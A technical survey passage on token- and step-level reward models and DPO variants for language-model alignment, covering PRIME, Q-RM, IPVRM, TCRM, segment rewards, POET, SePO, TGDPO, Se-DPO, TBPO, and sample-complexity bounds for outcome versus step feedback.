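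At the start, the scorer equals the reference policy, so every token scores zero and the policy learns only from outcomes. The token scores become informative as the scorer learns.

PRIME computes the contributions of the token scores and the outcomes separately and adds them, because combining the raw values can make training unstable. For token $t$ of response $i$ among $K$ responses to the same prompt, the advantage is

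$$A^i_t = \sum_{s=t}^{H_i} \gamma^{s-t}\Big[r_\phi(y^i_s) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \bar r_\phi(y^j)\Big] + r_o(y^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_o(y^j).$$

Here $r_\phi(y^i_s)$ is a token's log-ratio, $\bar r_\phi(y^j)$ is the average token log-ratio in response $j$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $r_o$ is the outcome. If two of four responses are correct, the outcome term gives every token of a correct response $1 - \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.67$. If the token scores from some point onward fall short of the baseline by 0.2 in total, the advantage at that point is $0.67 - 0.2 = 0.47$.

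Updating the scorer during training matters because a policy can learn to exploit a fixed scorer's errors, and because its text gradually becomes less like the scorer's training data. In the paper's experiments, a frozen scorer became less accurate during training, while an updated one became more accurate. Collecting human step labels for every round would be far too expensive, but PRIME updates the scorer with outcome labels it has to collect anyway. Updating the scorer took 151 of the 680 seconds in an average training step.

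Cui and colleagues also tried using the scorer as a value model, subtracting the partial sum before a token from the outcome. Using the log-ratios as rewards worked much better, and they concluded that process reward models are more useful than value models. But without discounting, the log-ratios from token $t$ onward add up to the whole response's log-ratio minus the same partial sum. The two versions therefore differ only by the response's total log-ratio, which is the same for all its tokens, so the improvement did not come from dividing credit more finely within a response.

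PRIME also changes the policy's objective by adding the log-ratios to the outcome reward instead of dividing that reward among tokens. The identity between log-ratio and advantage assumes a penalty for diverging from the reference policy. The researchers set that penalty to zero, so the identity doesn't apply to the policy's objective.

### From correct answers to human preferences

Implicit process rewards and PRIME mostly use right-or-wrong labels from programs rather than human preferences. The forecast identity still holds in full because it requires only the log-ratio form. Yuan and colleagues also trained scorers with DPO, but each pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect solution.

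Updating the scorer in every round is harder with human preferences. PRIME labels 1,024 new responses per round, which a program can do cheaply but human annotators cannot. A reward model fitted to earlier preferences could provide the labels, and Cui and colleagues allow for this, but the scorer would then inherit the reward model's errors and add no new human judgment. Pairs of right and wrong answers also contain no disagreement, so they don't show how much better one response is than the other.

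*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) replaces PRIME's cross-entropy loss with a DPO-style loss on pairs of attempts at the same task. It uses the policy from the previous round as the reference and scores each action of an agent rather than each token. Because it needs only a ranking of attempts, it is closer than PRIME to learning from preferences. As in DPO's derivation, the values cancel only if the agent's environment responds predictably.

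### Q-RM: a scorer that doesn't write

A DPO-style scorer uses the same probabilities to generate text and to measure its quality. In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that these uses conflict, since a poorly trained model may assign high probability to a wrong token. They also object to the reference policy because it adds computation and can produce extreme probability ratios. In one of their examples, a DPO model gives large rewards to line breaks in both the correct and the incorrect solution but overlooks the numbers that decide the answer.

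The argument about confidence is weaker than it sounds, because even a token to which the model gives a high probability scores zero if training has left that probability unchanged. Still, Yuan and colleagues found signs of a conflict. The model they trained with DPO to use as a scorer solved 45.2% of a set of mathematics problems before this training and only 25.8% afterwards.

Chen and colleagues' model, Q-RM, scores a token by its logit $Z(s,a)$ and never generates text. Their derivation treats the softmax of the logits as a "discriminative" policy, $\phi$. If $\phi$ is the best policy for a reward plus a bonus for randomness, its logits equal the Q-values up to a scale factor and a shift that depends only on the state, as in the derivation of DPO. They also assume that annotators compare the average reward per token instead of the total, so that long responses have no built-in advantage.

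The resulting preference formula contains $\log \phi$, which requires a sum over the whole vocabulary at every token. To avoid computing it, they subtract the largest logit in each state and show that the remaining sum contributes at most the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. They then assume that the best policy nearly always picks the same token in a given state, which makes the entropy close to zero. The largest logits remain, along with a leftover from the prompt's value, which no longer cancels when two responses differ in length. They replace all of this with one constant, $\gamma$:

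$$P(y^w \succ y^l) = \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_t Z(s^w_t,a^w_t) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_t Z(s^l_t,a^l_t)\Big] - \gamma\Big),$$

where $N$ and $M$ are the lengths of the two responses. In the experiments $\beta$ is 0.2 and $\gamma$ is 2.

The assumption of low entropy doesn't always hold. In the two-token example, the best policy writes aa only 60% of the time. Replacing the largest logits with a constant is harder to justify. A logit shows how good a token is only relative to the other logits in the same state, but the simplified loss includes only tokens that the two responses used. Adding 5 to every logit after a given opening would leave $\phi$ unchanged but alter this loss. An ordinary token-reward model that averages its rewards would have the same loss, so training gives no reason to read $Z$ as a Q-value rather than as an immediate reward.

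Q-RM's use in reinforcement learning depends on interpreting the token score $Z$ as a Q-value. The simplest version standardises the scores across a batch, then multiplies each token's update by its score. The PPO version first subtracts the output of a learned value model and the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Neither version adds the scores of later tokens, because a Q-value already includes expected later rewards. If $Z$ were an immediate reward, training would ignore a token's later consequences.

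For mathematics, the preference pairs again came from checked answers. Nine models wrote 108 solutions to each problem, and the researchers paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. This produced about 45,000 pairs for one benchmark and 95,000 for the other. For reading comprehension and general instructions, they used existing preference datasets.

### Training every prefix

All of these scorers learn only from a combined score for the whole response, but reinforcement learning then uses the parts of that score. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with Q-RM's, see this mismatch as the main weakness of implicit process rewards. Their model, IPVRM, keeps the log-ratio but trains it to predict the outcome from every prefix. At each token, it divides the partial sum $q_t$ by the number of tokens so far and applies the cross-entropy loss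 to the result, using the label of the finished response.

Suppose the same opening occurs in ten sampled solutions, and seven of them reach the correct answer. The opening is labeled 1 seven times and 0 three times, which pushes its predicted chance of success towards 70%. A flawed step before a correct answer also gets a 1, but across many solutions the labels average out to the step's success rate under the policy that wrote those solutions. Gao and colleagues also balance the data and add a margin that separates the two classes more sharply, so the scores are no longer exact probabilities.

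The reward for a token is still its log-ratio, $q_t - q_{t-1}$, which isn't divided by length as the score is in training. If the normalised score stays at 0.5, $q_t$ grows by 0.5 with every token, so each token is rewarded even though the chance of success hasn't changed. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the difference doesn't measure a change in probability, and they keep the checked outcome in the training signal. Since the scorer provides a log-ratio for every token in the vocabulary, they also update the policy on likely tokens that it didn't sample.

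Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, applies a similar idea to preference pairs. The method, TCRM, trains an ordinary reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss and adds two penalties for each response:

$$a_1 \sum_{t<H} \big(r_\phi(x,y_{\le t}) - r_\phi(x,y)\big)^2 + a_2 \sum_{t<H} \big(r_\phi(x,y_{\le t}) - r_\phi(x,y_{\le t+1})\big)^2.$$

One penalty pulls each prefix's score towards the final score, and a second pulls it towards the next prefix's score. Training treats the later score as a fixed target, so the penalties don't pull the final score towards the earlier ones. The first penalty is minimized when each prefix's score equals the expected final score given the text so far.

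RED's prefix scores lack this property, so RED could penalise the harmless "and" in "nitrogen oxygen and argon". If the training responses continued as the policy did in that example, TCRM would push the score after "and" towards the expected 1.8. But the expectation is based on the responses in the training data, and a policy in training may continue differently. Nikulkov's tests also show that the scores match the expected values only approximately. TCRM has mainly been used so far as a value model for PPO, although differences between successive scores could also serve as token rewards.

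### Choosing the unit

A single token may be too small to judge. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that many tokens are fragments, such as "Brit" or "redd", whose contribution depends on what follows. Scoring only the whole response avoids this problem but delays the reward until the end, so the researchers learn rewards for segments, which are short runs of tokens that form a meaningful unit.

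They start a new segment wherever the entropy of the reference policy's next-token predictions exceeds a chosen cutoff. Entropy is usually low inside a phrase, where the next token is easy to predict, and higher at the start of a new one. In the answer about atmospheric gases, "dioxide" is easy to predict after "carbon", so the two words would probably form one segment, and the model wouldn't have to divide the blame between them.

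Scoring longer units also reduces ambiguity. Whole-response preferences leave one value undetermined for every unfinished response, but a segment model has to fill in only the values at segment boundaries. Treating the whole response as one segment removes the ambiguity, but the single score no longer distinguishes between parts of the response.

The segment model outputs one reward per segment, and the Bradley–Terry loss compares the average segment rewards of the two responses. Yin and colleagues chose the average after looking at their data, where the preferred responses seemed better throughout, and they say other datasets may need a different rule. Reinforcement learning then maximises the sum of the segment rewards, which can reverse a preference. For example, a response with three segments worth 1 each has a higher average than a response with six segments worth 0.8 each, but a lower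 sum (3 against 4.8).

Normalisation can reduce this problem. The researchers found that segment rewards vary with their position in the response, so they fit the mean and spread as functions of position, subtract the mean and divide by the spread. If the mean were 0.9 everywhere, subtracting it would change the two sums to 0.3 and −0.6, which restores the right order. Because position is measured as the fraction of the response completed, a segment's reward depends on how many segments follow it. Finally, because a segment can contain about twenty tokens, they split its reward equally among them.

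Units larger than a token may suit some tasks better. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) scores whole turns of a conversation and cites evidence that token-level implicit rewards often generalise poorly. For mathematics, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses a separate output layer to learn step scores from outcome labels, and reads the scores at the breaks between steps. Inserting break markers is harder with a log-ratio scorer, because the extra tokens change the probabilities it uses to compute scores.

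| Method | Trains on | Outputs | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTO, Zhong and colleagues | Preference pairs | DPO log-ratio per token, plus a terminal reward | The DPO model is close to the best policy, and its scores remain valid as the policy changes |
| Implicit process rewards, Yuan and colleagues | Right-or-wrong labels, or pairs made from them | Log-ratio per token or step | A scorer that judges whole responses well also divides the credit well |
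| PRIME, Cui and colleagues | Outcome labels on the policy's new responses | Log-ratio per token, added to the outcome | A cheap and reliable check of every response |
| Q-RM, Chen and colleagues | Preference pairs, including right–wrong pairs | Logit per token, used as a Q-value | A nearly deterministic best policy, and one constant offset for all pairs |
| IPVRM, Gao and colleagues | Right-or-wrong labels, applied to every prefix | Success score per prefix, log-ratio per token | Sampled responses resemble what the current policy would write |
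| TCRM, Nikulkov | Preference pairs | Expected final score per prefix | Training responses continue as the policy's would |
| Segment rewards, Yin and colleagues | Preference pairs | Reward per segment, split evenly among its tokens | Entropy marks meaningful boundaries, and average segment quality explains preferences |

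## Can token-level credit be built into the preference loss?

The scorers described so far supply token scores to a reinforcement learning algorithm, as in Reinforced Token Optimization. Other methods keep DPO's simpler setup of a fixed set of pairs and one loss, but change the loss so that some tokens count more than others. These methods collect no token labels, so they must get the token weights from a model's probabilities or from an assumption.

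### What DPO does to each token

Let $\Delta = m_\theta(y^w) - m_\theta(y^l)$ be the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and the rejected response. The DPO loss for the pair is $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$, and gradient descent moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^w_t \mid s^w_t) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^l_t \mid s^l_t)\Big].$$

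The factor in front is close to $\beta$ when the model confidently ranks the pair in the wrong order and close to zero when it confidently ranks the pair correctly. It is the same for every token, so training pushes up the probability of every token in the preferred response and pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected one, including any correct "nitrogen".

Token probabilities still change by different amounts, because the gradient inside the brackets depends on the model. The gradient with respect to a token's own logit is one minus the token's current probability, so it is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 99% and 0.9 for one with a probability of 10%. It depends on how predictable the token is, not on how good it is. If both responses begin with the same words, the two sums cancel exactly over those words.

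The rest of the credit assignment comes from averaging over pairs. In the two-token example, aa beats both ba and bb. The pair with ba lowers the score of *a* after *b*, and the pair with bb lowers the score of *b* after *b*. If the dataset contains both pairs equally often, these effects cancel and both tokens correctly keep a score of zero after *b*. If it contains only the pair with ba, training wrongly lowers the score of *a* after *b*.

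### Do early tokens get too little weight?

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, argue that tokens should not be weighted equally when a model writes from left to right. The model is least certain about its first tokens, and a mistake there carries over into everything that follows, but those tokens make up only a small part of a sum over hundreds. The paper calls this mismatch between the training objective and how the model generates text the reward–generation gap.

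This could happen through the shared factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$. Suppose 200 later tokens each add 0.02 to $\Delta$. Together they raise $\Delta$ from 0 to 4, which reduces $\sigma(-\Delta)$ from 0.5 to 0.018. The model then learns almost nothing more about the early tokens from that pair, whether or not it has learned to write a good opening.

To test the idea, Xiao and colleagues cut 1,000 pairs of responses at various points, had a model complete the openings, and scored the results with a reward model. Openings from preferred responses led to higher-scoring completions even when the openings were only a few tokens long. The difference in scores grew with longer openings and then levelled off.

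The proposed remedy, POET, truncates the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one and then runs DPO as usual. In theory, this leaves the best policy unchanged if annotators judge a partial response by its reward so far plus the value still to come, but POET reuses the preference labels given to the full responses. Truncation preserved the quality ranking in 91% to 98% of cases, again according to a reward model.

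POET raised the length-corrected win rate of a DPO-trained Mistral 7B from 12.9% to 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the uncorrected rate fell. The win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical queries, also fell, from 36.3% to 29.1%.

The emphasis on early tokens probably explains only part of the gain. SamPO, an earlier method that computes the DPO reward from a random subset of tokens from anywhere in the response, reached 22.4% in the same Mistral test, while D²PO, which explicitly gives early tokens more weight, reached only 15.1%. Most of DPO's improvement therefore seems to come from removing the effect of unequal lengths. The evidence for emphasizing early tokens is stronger with SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses the average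 log-probability per token and no reference policy. SamPO didn't help SimPO (19.6% against 20.0% without it), but POET raised its rate to 24.2%.

Early tokens are not always decisive, either. The gas answers differ only at the end, and Xiao and colleagues warn against using POET for mathematics, where the final answer matters most. POET lowered the win rate by 2.8 points on one of their datasets, where the cut preserved the ranking in 93.8% of cases.

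### Adding a divergence term

Token-level DPO, which Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a term for each prefix. As Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, summarise the loss, a token's score becomes

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big).$$

Log-ratios have a negative average over the reference policy's choices. The extra term offsets this, making the average score zero in every state.

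The added term depends on the prefix, not on the token chosen, and the factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is still the same for every token in the pair. The term does change the gradient on a chosen token's logit, which is now proportional to one minus the token's probability under the *reference* policy, a factor that does not shrink as a preferred token becomes likely. But the loss still cannot treat "nitrogen" and "carbon" in a rejected answer differently according to their quality.

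Comparisons of Token-level DPO with DPO differ between papers. Zhu and colleagues found the two within about one point of each other on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard across three instruction-tuned models. The small gap is unsurprising, because they scaled the divergence term by 0.01. In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that Token-level DPO's average over six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks was 1.7 points above DPO's on Llama 3 8B and 0.9 below it on Mistral 7B.

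### Using DPO's scores as weights

A more direct approach is to train a DPO model, read off its token log-ratios, and use them to decide which tokens matter in a second round of training.

*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents SePO, which either trains on a token or leaves it out. A small model trained with DPO scores every token in the dataset. The policy then trains only on the 30% of tokens with the highest scores in each preferred response and the 30% with the lowest scores in each rejected one. A correct "nitrogen" in a rejected answer would therefore not be penalized if the scorer gave it a high score.

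The scorer can be much smaller than the policy. A scorer with 410 million parameters selected tokens for a policy with 6.9 billion, which then scored 13.0% on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, against 12.8% for the same policy trained with DPO. But the scorer needs enough data. When it was trained on less than half of the preference pairs, Llama-2-Chat 7B ended up worse than before training.

TGDPO, Zhu and colleagues' method, keeps every token but changes its weight. Its loss is

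$$-\log \sigma\Big(\sum_t \beta f_w(\hat r^w_t)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w_t \mid s^w_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w_t \mid s^w_t)} - \sum_t \beta f_l(\hat r^l_t)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l_t \mid s^l_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l_t \mid s^l_t)}\Big),$$

where $\hat r_t$ is an existing token reward, in practice the log-ratio from an earlier DPO model. The weights are $f_w = 1 + \alpha \hat r_t$ for the preferred response and $f_l = 1 - \alpha \hat r_t$ for the rejected one. With $\alpha = 1$, a "nitrogen" that scores +0.5 in a rejected answer gets a weight of 0.5. Zhu and colleagues write that training would gradually raise the probability of such a token. By the formula it only pushes the token down half as hard, because the weights have to stay positive.

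The derivation gives each token its own penalty strength, $\beta f(\hat r_t)$, and solves for the best policy one prefix at a time, as if a token had no effect on later rewards. The reward of a token is then

$$r_t = \beta f(\hat r_t)\log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \beta f(\hat r_t)\log Z(s_t).$$

DPO's single $Z(x)$ cancels, but here every prefix has its own such term. Two responses pass through different prefixes, so a remainder $\delta$ is left inside the sigmoid. Zhu and colleagues drop $\delta$ and prove that the preference probability has the same maxima with or without it, because the sigmoid always increases and $\delta$ doesn't depend on the policy being trained.

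This is true of a single preference probability but not of a fit to many labels. Suppose six of seven annotators prefer one response, and the same $f$ applies to winners and losers. The fit then sets the whole expression inside the sigmoid to $\log 6 \approx 1.79$. Without $\delta$, training sets the policy's part alone to 1.79, which is wrong by $\delta$. The theorem would also imply that other changes are harmless when they are not. For example, Zhu and colleagues use it to derive R-DPO from plain DPO, but R-DPO adds a term for the difference in length in order to change what the policy learns about length.

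*Se-DPO* also starts with a separate penalty strength $\beta_t$ for each token. It multiplies each token's log-ratio by a weight $c_t = \beta/\beta_t$, and a larger $c_t$ lets the policy move further from the reference at that token. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the remainder doesn't cancel. It treats the loss as an approximation and limits the error by keeping the average weight in each response at 1.

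To choose the weights, the method treats each log-ratio as a noisy estimate of a true token reward. The weights that minimize noise for a given amount of signal are proportional to the size of the reward divided by the variance of the noise. Neither quantity is known, so a small network computes the weight from the size of the current log-ratio and the entropy of the reference policy, which tends to be high where log-ratios are noisy. The network learns from the preference loss, so training never compares its weights with the actual quality of a token.

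These token weights change as the policy trains. Only about a third of the tokens in the top fifth by weight early in training were still there at the end. Freezing the token weights after a short warm-up removed most of the benefit. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on one set of labels, won 31.2% of Arena-Hard comparisons with frozen token weights, 42.6% with updated ones, and 30.4% with DPO.

### Comparing next tokens

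Nguyen and colleagues change the preference model itself. Their method, TBPO, assumes that at each position $t$ there is a preference between the next tokens of the two responses:

$$P(y^w_t \succ y^l_t) = \sigma\big(S(s^w_t, y^w_t) - S(s^l_t, y^l_t)\big).$$

In one version, TBPO-Q, the score $S$ is the expected reward if the reference policy writes the rest of the response. In the other, TBPO-A, $S$ is the corresponding advantage.

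The target is the policy that makes the best choice of each token on the assumption that the reference policy continues afterwards. This differs slightly from DPO's optimum. In the two-token example it starts with *a* 77.6% of the time instead of 80%. For this policy, $S$ in TBPO-Q equals the token log-ratio plus $\beta \log Z(s_t)$. Writing $m_t$ for the token log-ratio, the odds that the loser's token is better are

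$$R_t = \exp\Big(-\big[m^w_t - m^l_t + \beta \log Z(s^w_t) - \beta \log Z(s^l_t)\big]\Big).$$

Training fits these odds to the data with a Bregman divergence, a family of measures of mismatch. One member of the family gives DPO's logistic loss at every position, averaged over the length $T$ of the shorter response:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log(1 + R_t).$$

The experiments use another member of the family, which replaces $\log(1+R_t)$ with $\tfrac14(R_t + \log R_t)$ up to a constant. With either choice, each position has its own outer factor, so positions where the model still favours the loser's token get a stronger push. DPO cannot do this because it applies the same factor to every position. A small network estimates the $Z$ terms, which correct for one prefix already being better than the other.

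No annotator compared two next tokens, so an assumption has to connect this model to the labels. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the probability of preferring one opening to another is the product of the preferences at each position. This can't describe how people choose. If each word and full stop is one token, the two gas answers share their first 15 tokens, and the preference at each of those positions is 50% because the tokens are identical. The product gives answer A about a 0.002% chance of winning, although annotators choose it 88% of the time. The derivation also replaces the label on each opening with the label on the whole response. Nguyen and colleagues deny that they merely copy the label to every position. They call the result a surrogate controlled by the correction for prefixes.

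There is a better justification for TBPO-Q. If the reference policy wrote both responses, then among many pairs with the same two openings, the share of wins for one opening reflects the difference in expected reward between them. A label on the whole response is therefore a noisy but usable label on its opening, much as a right-or-wrong label on a full response is a noisy but usable label on each prefix when training a scorer. The match is only approximate, because the average of a sigmoid isn't the sigmoid of an average, and because preference datasets often contain responses from other models.

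This argument doesn't apply to TBPO-A. After "argon" and "carbon", the next tokens are a full stop and "dioxide". Each is the only sensible continuation of its prefix, so both have an advantage of zero and the model predicts a tie, but A still wins 88% of the labels. The two versions nevertheless performed almost identically. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to both versions estimating the same correction, but the exact corrections differ by the gap in value between the two prefixes. The similar performance therefore suggests that the gains don't depend much on the details of the derivation.

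### Results against DPO

The table gives results for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All are win rates in per cent except TBPO's, which is an average score over six benchmarks.

| Method | Model and test | DPO | Method | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SePO, Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-Chat 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 7.8 | 14.4 | Corrected for length; the loss also differs from DPO's in other ways |
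| TGDPO, Zhu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 41.7 | 43.9 | Both tuned; no correction for length |
| | Same model, Arena-Hard | 30.4 | 34.3 | Same |
| Se-DPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 41.7 | 47.2 | No correction for length in these figures |
| | Same model, Arena-Hard | 30.4 | 42.6 | Same |
| TBPO-A, Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, six benchmarks | 66.2 | 70.5 | DPO at a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1 |

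SePO's advantage over DPO overstates the value of selecting tokens, since its loss also averages over length and drops the reference policy. SimPO, which does both without selecting tokens, reached 13.6%. When Yang and colleagues varied the share of selected tokens, performance on the 7B model rose until about half the tokens were selected and then stayed level, so selection matched training on nearly all tokens but did not beat it. Selection helped more with poor data. On an older and weaker dataset, SePO raised the Arena-Hard win rate of Llama-2-Chat 13B from 12.0% to 13.6%, while DPO lowered it to 10.6%.

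TGDPO's gain is hard to attribute to its weights. In the Llama-3-8B setting shown here, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the earlier DPO model's $\beta$ is 0.01. Under the published formula, even a token that the earlier model had made ten times more likely would get a weight of only 1.012. The loss should then behave almost exactly like DPO with TGDPO's own $\beta$ of 0.1, yet DPO with that $\beta$ won only 34.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Either the code scales the token rewards differently from the formula, or something else explains the gain.

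*Se-DPO* reports the same figures for DPO as Zhu and colleagues, so they were probably copied rather than measured again. Se-DPO writes longer answers than DPO, although it reportedly keeps a large lead after a correction for length. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, it averaged 7.4 to DPO's 8.0, and 6.9 to DPO's 8.2 with a second set of labels. The experiments on both Se-DPO and TGDPO used reward models to choose the preferred responses, so the gains measure how well a policy learns from a reward model's rankings, not directly from people's.

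The main doubt about TBPO's advantage over DPO is tuning. Zhu and colleagues raised DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 6.9 points just by changing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01, and Nguyen and colleagues left it at 0.1. Length is less of a concern, because TBPO also did best in length-corrected comparisons on a dialogue dataset and gave shorter answers than DPO. Removing the correction for prefixes lowered TBPO's benchmark average from about 70.4 to 68.4, still 2.1 points above DPO. But TBPO, like POET, ignores every token beyond the length of the shorter response, and Nguyen and colleagues did not compare it with DPO trained on pairs cut the same way.

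## What does theory say is lost without step-level rewards?

Statistical theory measures the loss from labelling only whole responses by comparing how many labelled trajectories a learner needs with and without step-level rewards. The loss is modest if a trajectory's quality is the sum of its step rewards and different trajectories often pass through the same states. In text, different trajectories do not often share states, and some tasks also have a measure of quality that is not a sum of step rewards.

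### Two kinds of coverage

Most of these results concern a fixed dataset that some policy $\mu$ generated. The learner has to judge a target policy $\pi$ that behaves differently. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, and $d^\pi(\tau)$ the probability that it produces the whole trajectory $\tau$. The two measures of coverage are

$$C_{\text{sa}}(\pi) = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^\mu(s,a)}, \qquad C_{\text{traj}}(\pi) = \max_{\tau} \frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{d^\mu(\tau)}.$$

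A large value means the data rarely include something the target policy does often. $C_{\text{sa}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{traj}}$, because the probability of a state-action pair is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that pass through it.

The difference can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose a machine has two buttons, one of which is pressed at each of $H$ steps, and the state records only the number of presses so far. The presses in the data are uniformly random, while the target policy always presses one particular sequence. Each press in that sequence is twice as likely under the target policy as in the data, so $C_{\text{sa}} = 2$. The full sequence is $2^H$ times as likely, which is about a million times for 20 presses.

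With step-level feedback, a learner can estimate each step's reward separately, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is usually the relevant measure. Outcome feedback labels only complete trajectories, so it would seem to require $C_{\text{traj}}$.

The powers of $H$ below are not comparable between papers because the papers scale rewards differently. Jia and colleagues limit a trajectory's total reward to between 0 and 1. Ren and Xie limit each step's reward to that range, so their totals can reach $H$. An error of 1 in the total is therefore small on Ren and Xie's scale but the largest possible on Jia and colleagues' scale.

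### Turning outcomes into step rewards

Jia and colleagues analyse a simple procedure that splits the dataset in half. It fits a step reward $\hat r$ to the first half by least squares, so that the sum of $\hat r$ over each trajectory matches the recorded outcome. It then labels every step in the second half with $\hat r$ and runs any algorithm designed for step rewards.

Their first theorem bounds how far the fitted reward can misjudge a policy. Let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's true expected total reward and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ its expected total under the fitted reward. If the learner chooses from a finite set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate rewards that includes the true one, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every policy,

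$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of trajectories and $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. The bound contains $C_{\text{sa}}$ rather than $C_{\text{traj}}$. Algorithms with step rewards also need a number of trajectories proportional to $C_{\text{sa}}$ in the worst case, so outcome feedback costs at most an extra power of $H$.

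The theorem covers the values of policies, not the individual step rewards, which can still be wrong. It is therefore consistent with the fact that totals do not determine step rewards.

The proof rests on what the paper calls the change of trajectory measure lemma. Write $f(\tau)$ for the error of the fitted total on trajectory $\tau$. Up to constants and logarithms,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(\tau)^2] \lesssim H^3\, C_{\text{sa}}(\pi)\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f(\tau)^2].$$

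Large errors at single steps could cancel in the data but add up under a new policy. Suppose every trajectory passes through one junction with two routes in and two routes out, and the routes are chosen at random in the data. The fitted reward is too high by $e$ on one route in and too low by $e$ on the other, and likewise for the routes out. The errors then cancel on two of the four combinations, but the total is off by $2e$ on the other two. Since the data contain all four combinations, the errors show up in the regression.

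Errors go undetected only if the rewards on both routes in are too high by $e$ and those on both routes out are too low by $e$. Every policy's total is then correct, and the error amounts to potential-based shaping. More generally, at any state that appears often in the data, the accumulated error must be nearly the same however a trajectory got there. States where it varies must be rare in the data, and the target policy visits them at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often. The increase in error from switching policies therefore depends on the mismatch at single steps and does not multiply along the trajectory.

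The simple procedure needs good coverage of every policy the learner might choose, since the learner could otherwise pick one whose reward $\hat r$ overestimates. Jia and colleagues show that a pessimistic version, which gives low estimates where data are sparse, needs coverage only of the best policy.

### Preferences and DPO

The same lemma extends to comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. For DPO, let $J_\beta$ be the expected total reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference policy, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest possible total reward. Jia and colleagues prove that the policy $\hat\pi$ that DPO selects from a set $\Pi$ satisfies

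$$J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \lesssim H^{3/2} R_{\max}\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{\max_{\pi \in \Pi} C_{\text{sa}}(\pi)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The theorem assumes that each action leads to a predictable next state, that $\Pi$ contains the best policy, and that $\beta \log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}$ is at most $R_{\max}$ in absolute value for any policy in $\Pi$ and any trajectory. Earlier analyses of DPO generally relied on trajectory coverage.

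The exponential factor arises because the feedback consists of comparisons. To keep the error fixed, the number of pairs has to grow with $R_{\max}^2 e^{4R_{\max}}$, so raising $R_{\max}$ from 1 to 3 multiplies the number of pairs by about 27,000. When one response is much better than the other, a comparison gives little information about the size of the gap. If their total rewards differ by 10, annotators choose the worse response about once in 22,000 comparisons, and if they differ by 11, about once in 60,000, so telling these cases apart takes tens of thousands of labels.

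### How much does a single score cost?

Ren and Xie determine more exactly how much data is needed to learn from outcome feedback. Their algorithm fits a step reward and a value function together and evaluates policies pessimistically. If the candidate functions are rich enough, it finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy $\pi^*$ from about $H^4 C_{\text{sa}}(\pi^*)/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case, even with $C_{\text{sa}} \le 2$. For step rewards, they cite an earlier lower bound of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$.

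Because totals can be as large as $H$ here, a sensible target for $\varepsilon$ is a fixed fraction of $H$. The two expressions then grow like $H^2$ and $H$, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the number of trajectories needed with outcome feedback but only doubles the lower bound for step rewards.

The hard problem behind the $H^4$ result is the button machine. At each step one button earns $(1+\Delta)/2$ and the other $(1-\Delta)/2$, and the learner has to find the better one from random presses. The label is either 0 or $H$, drawn at random so that its average equals the sum of the rewards earned.

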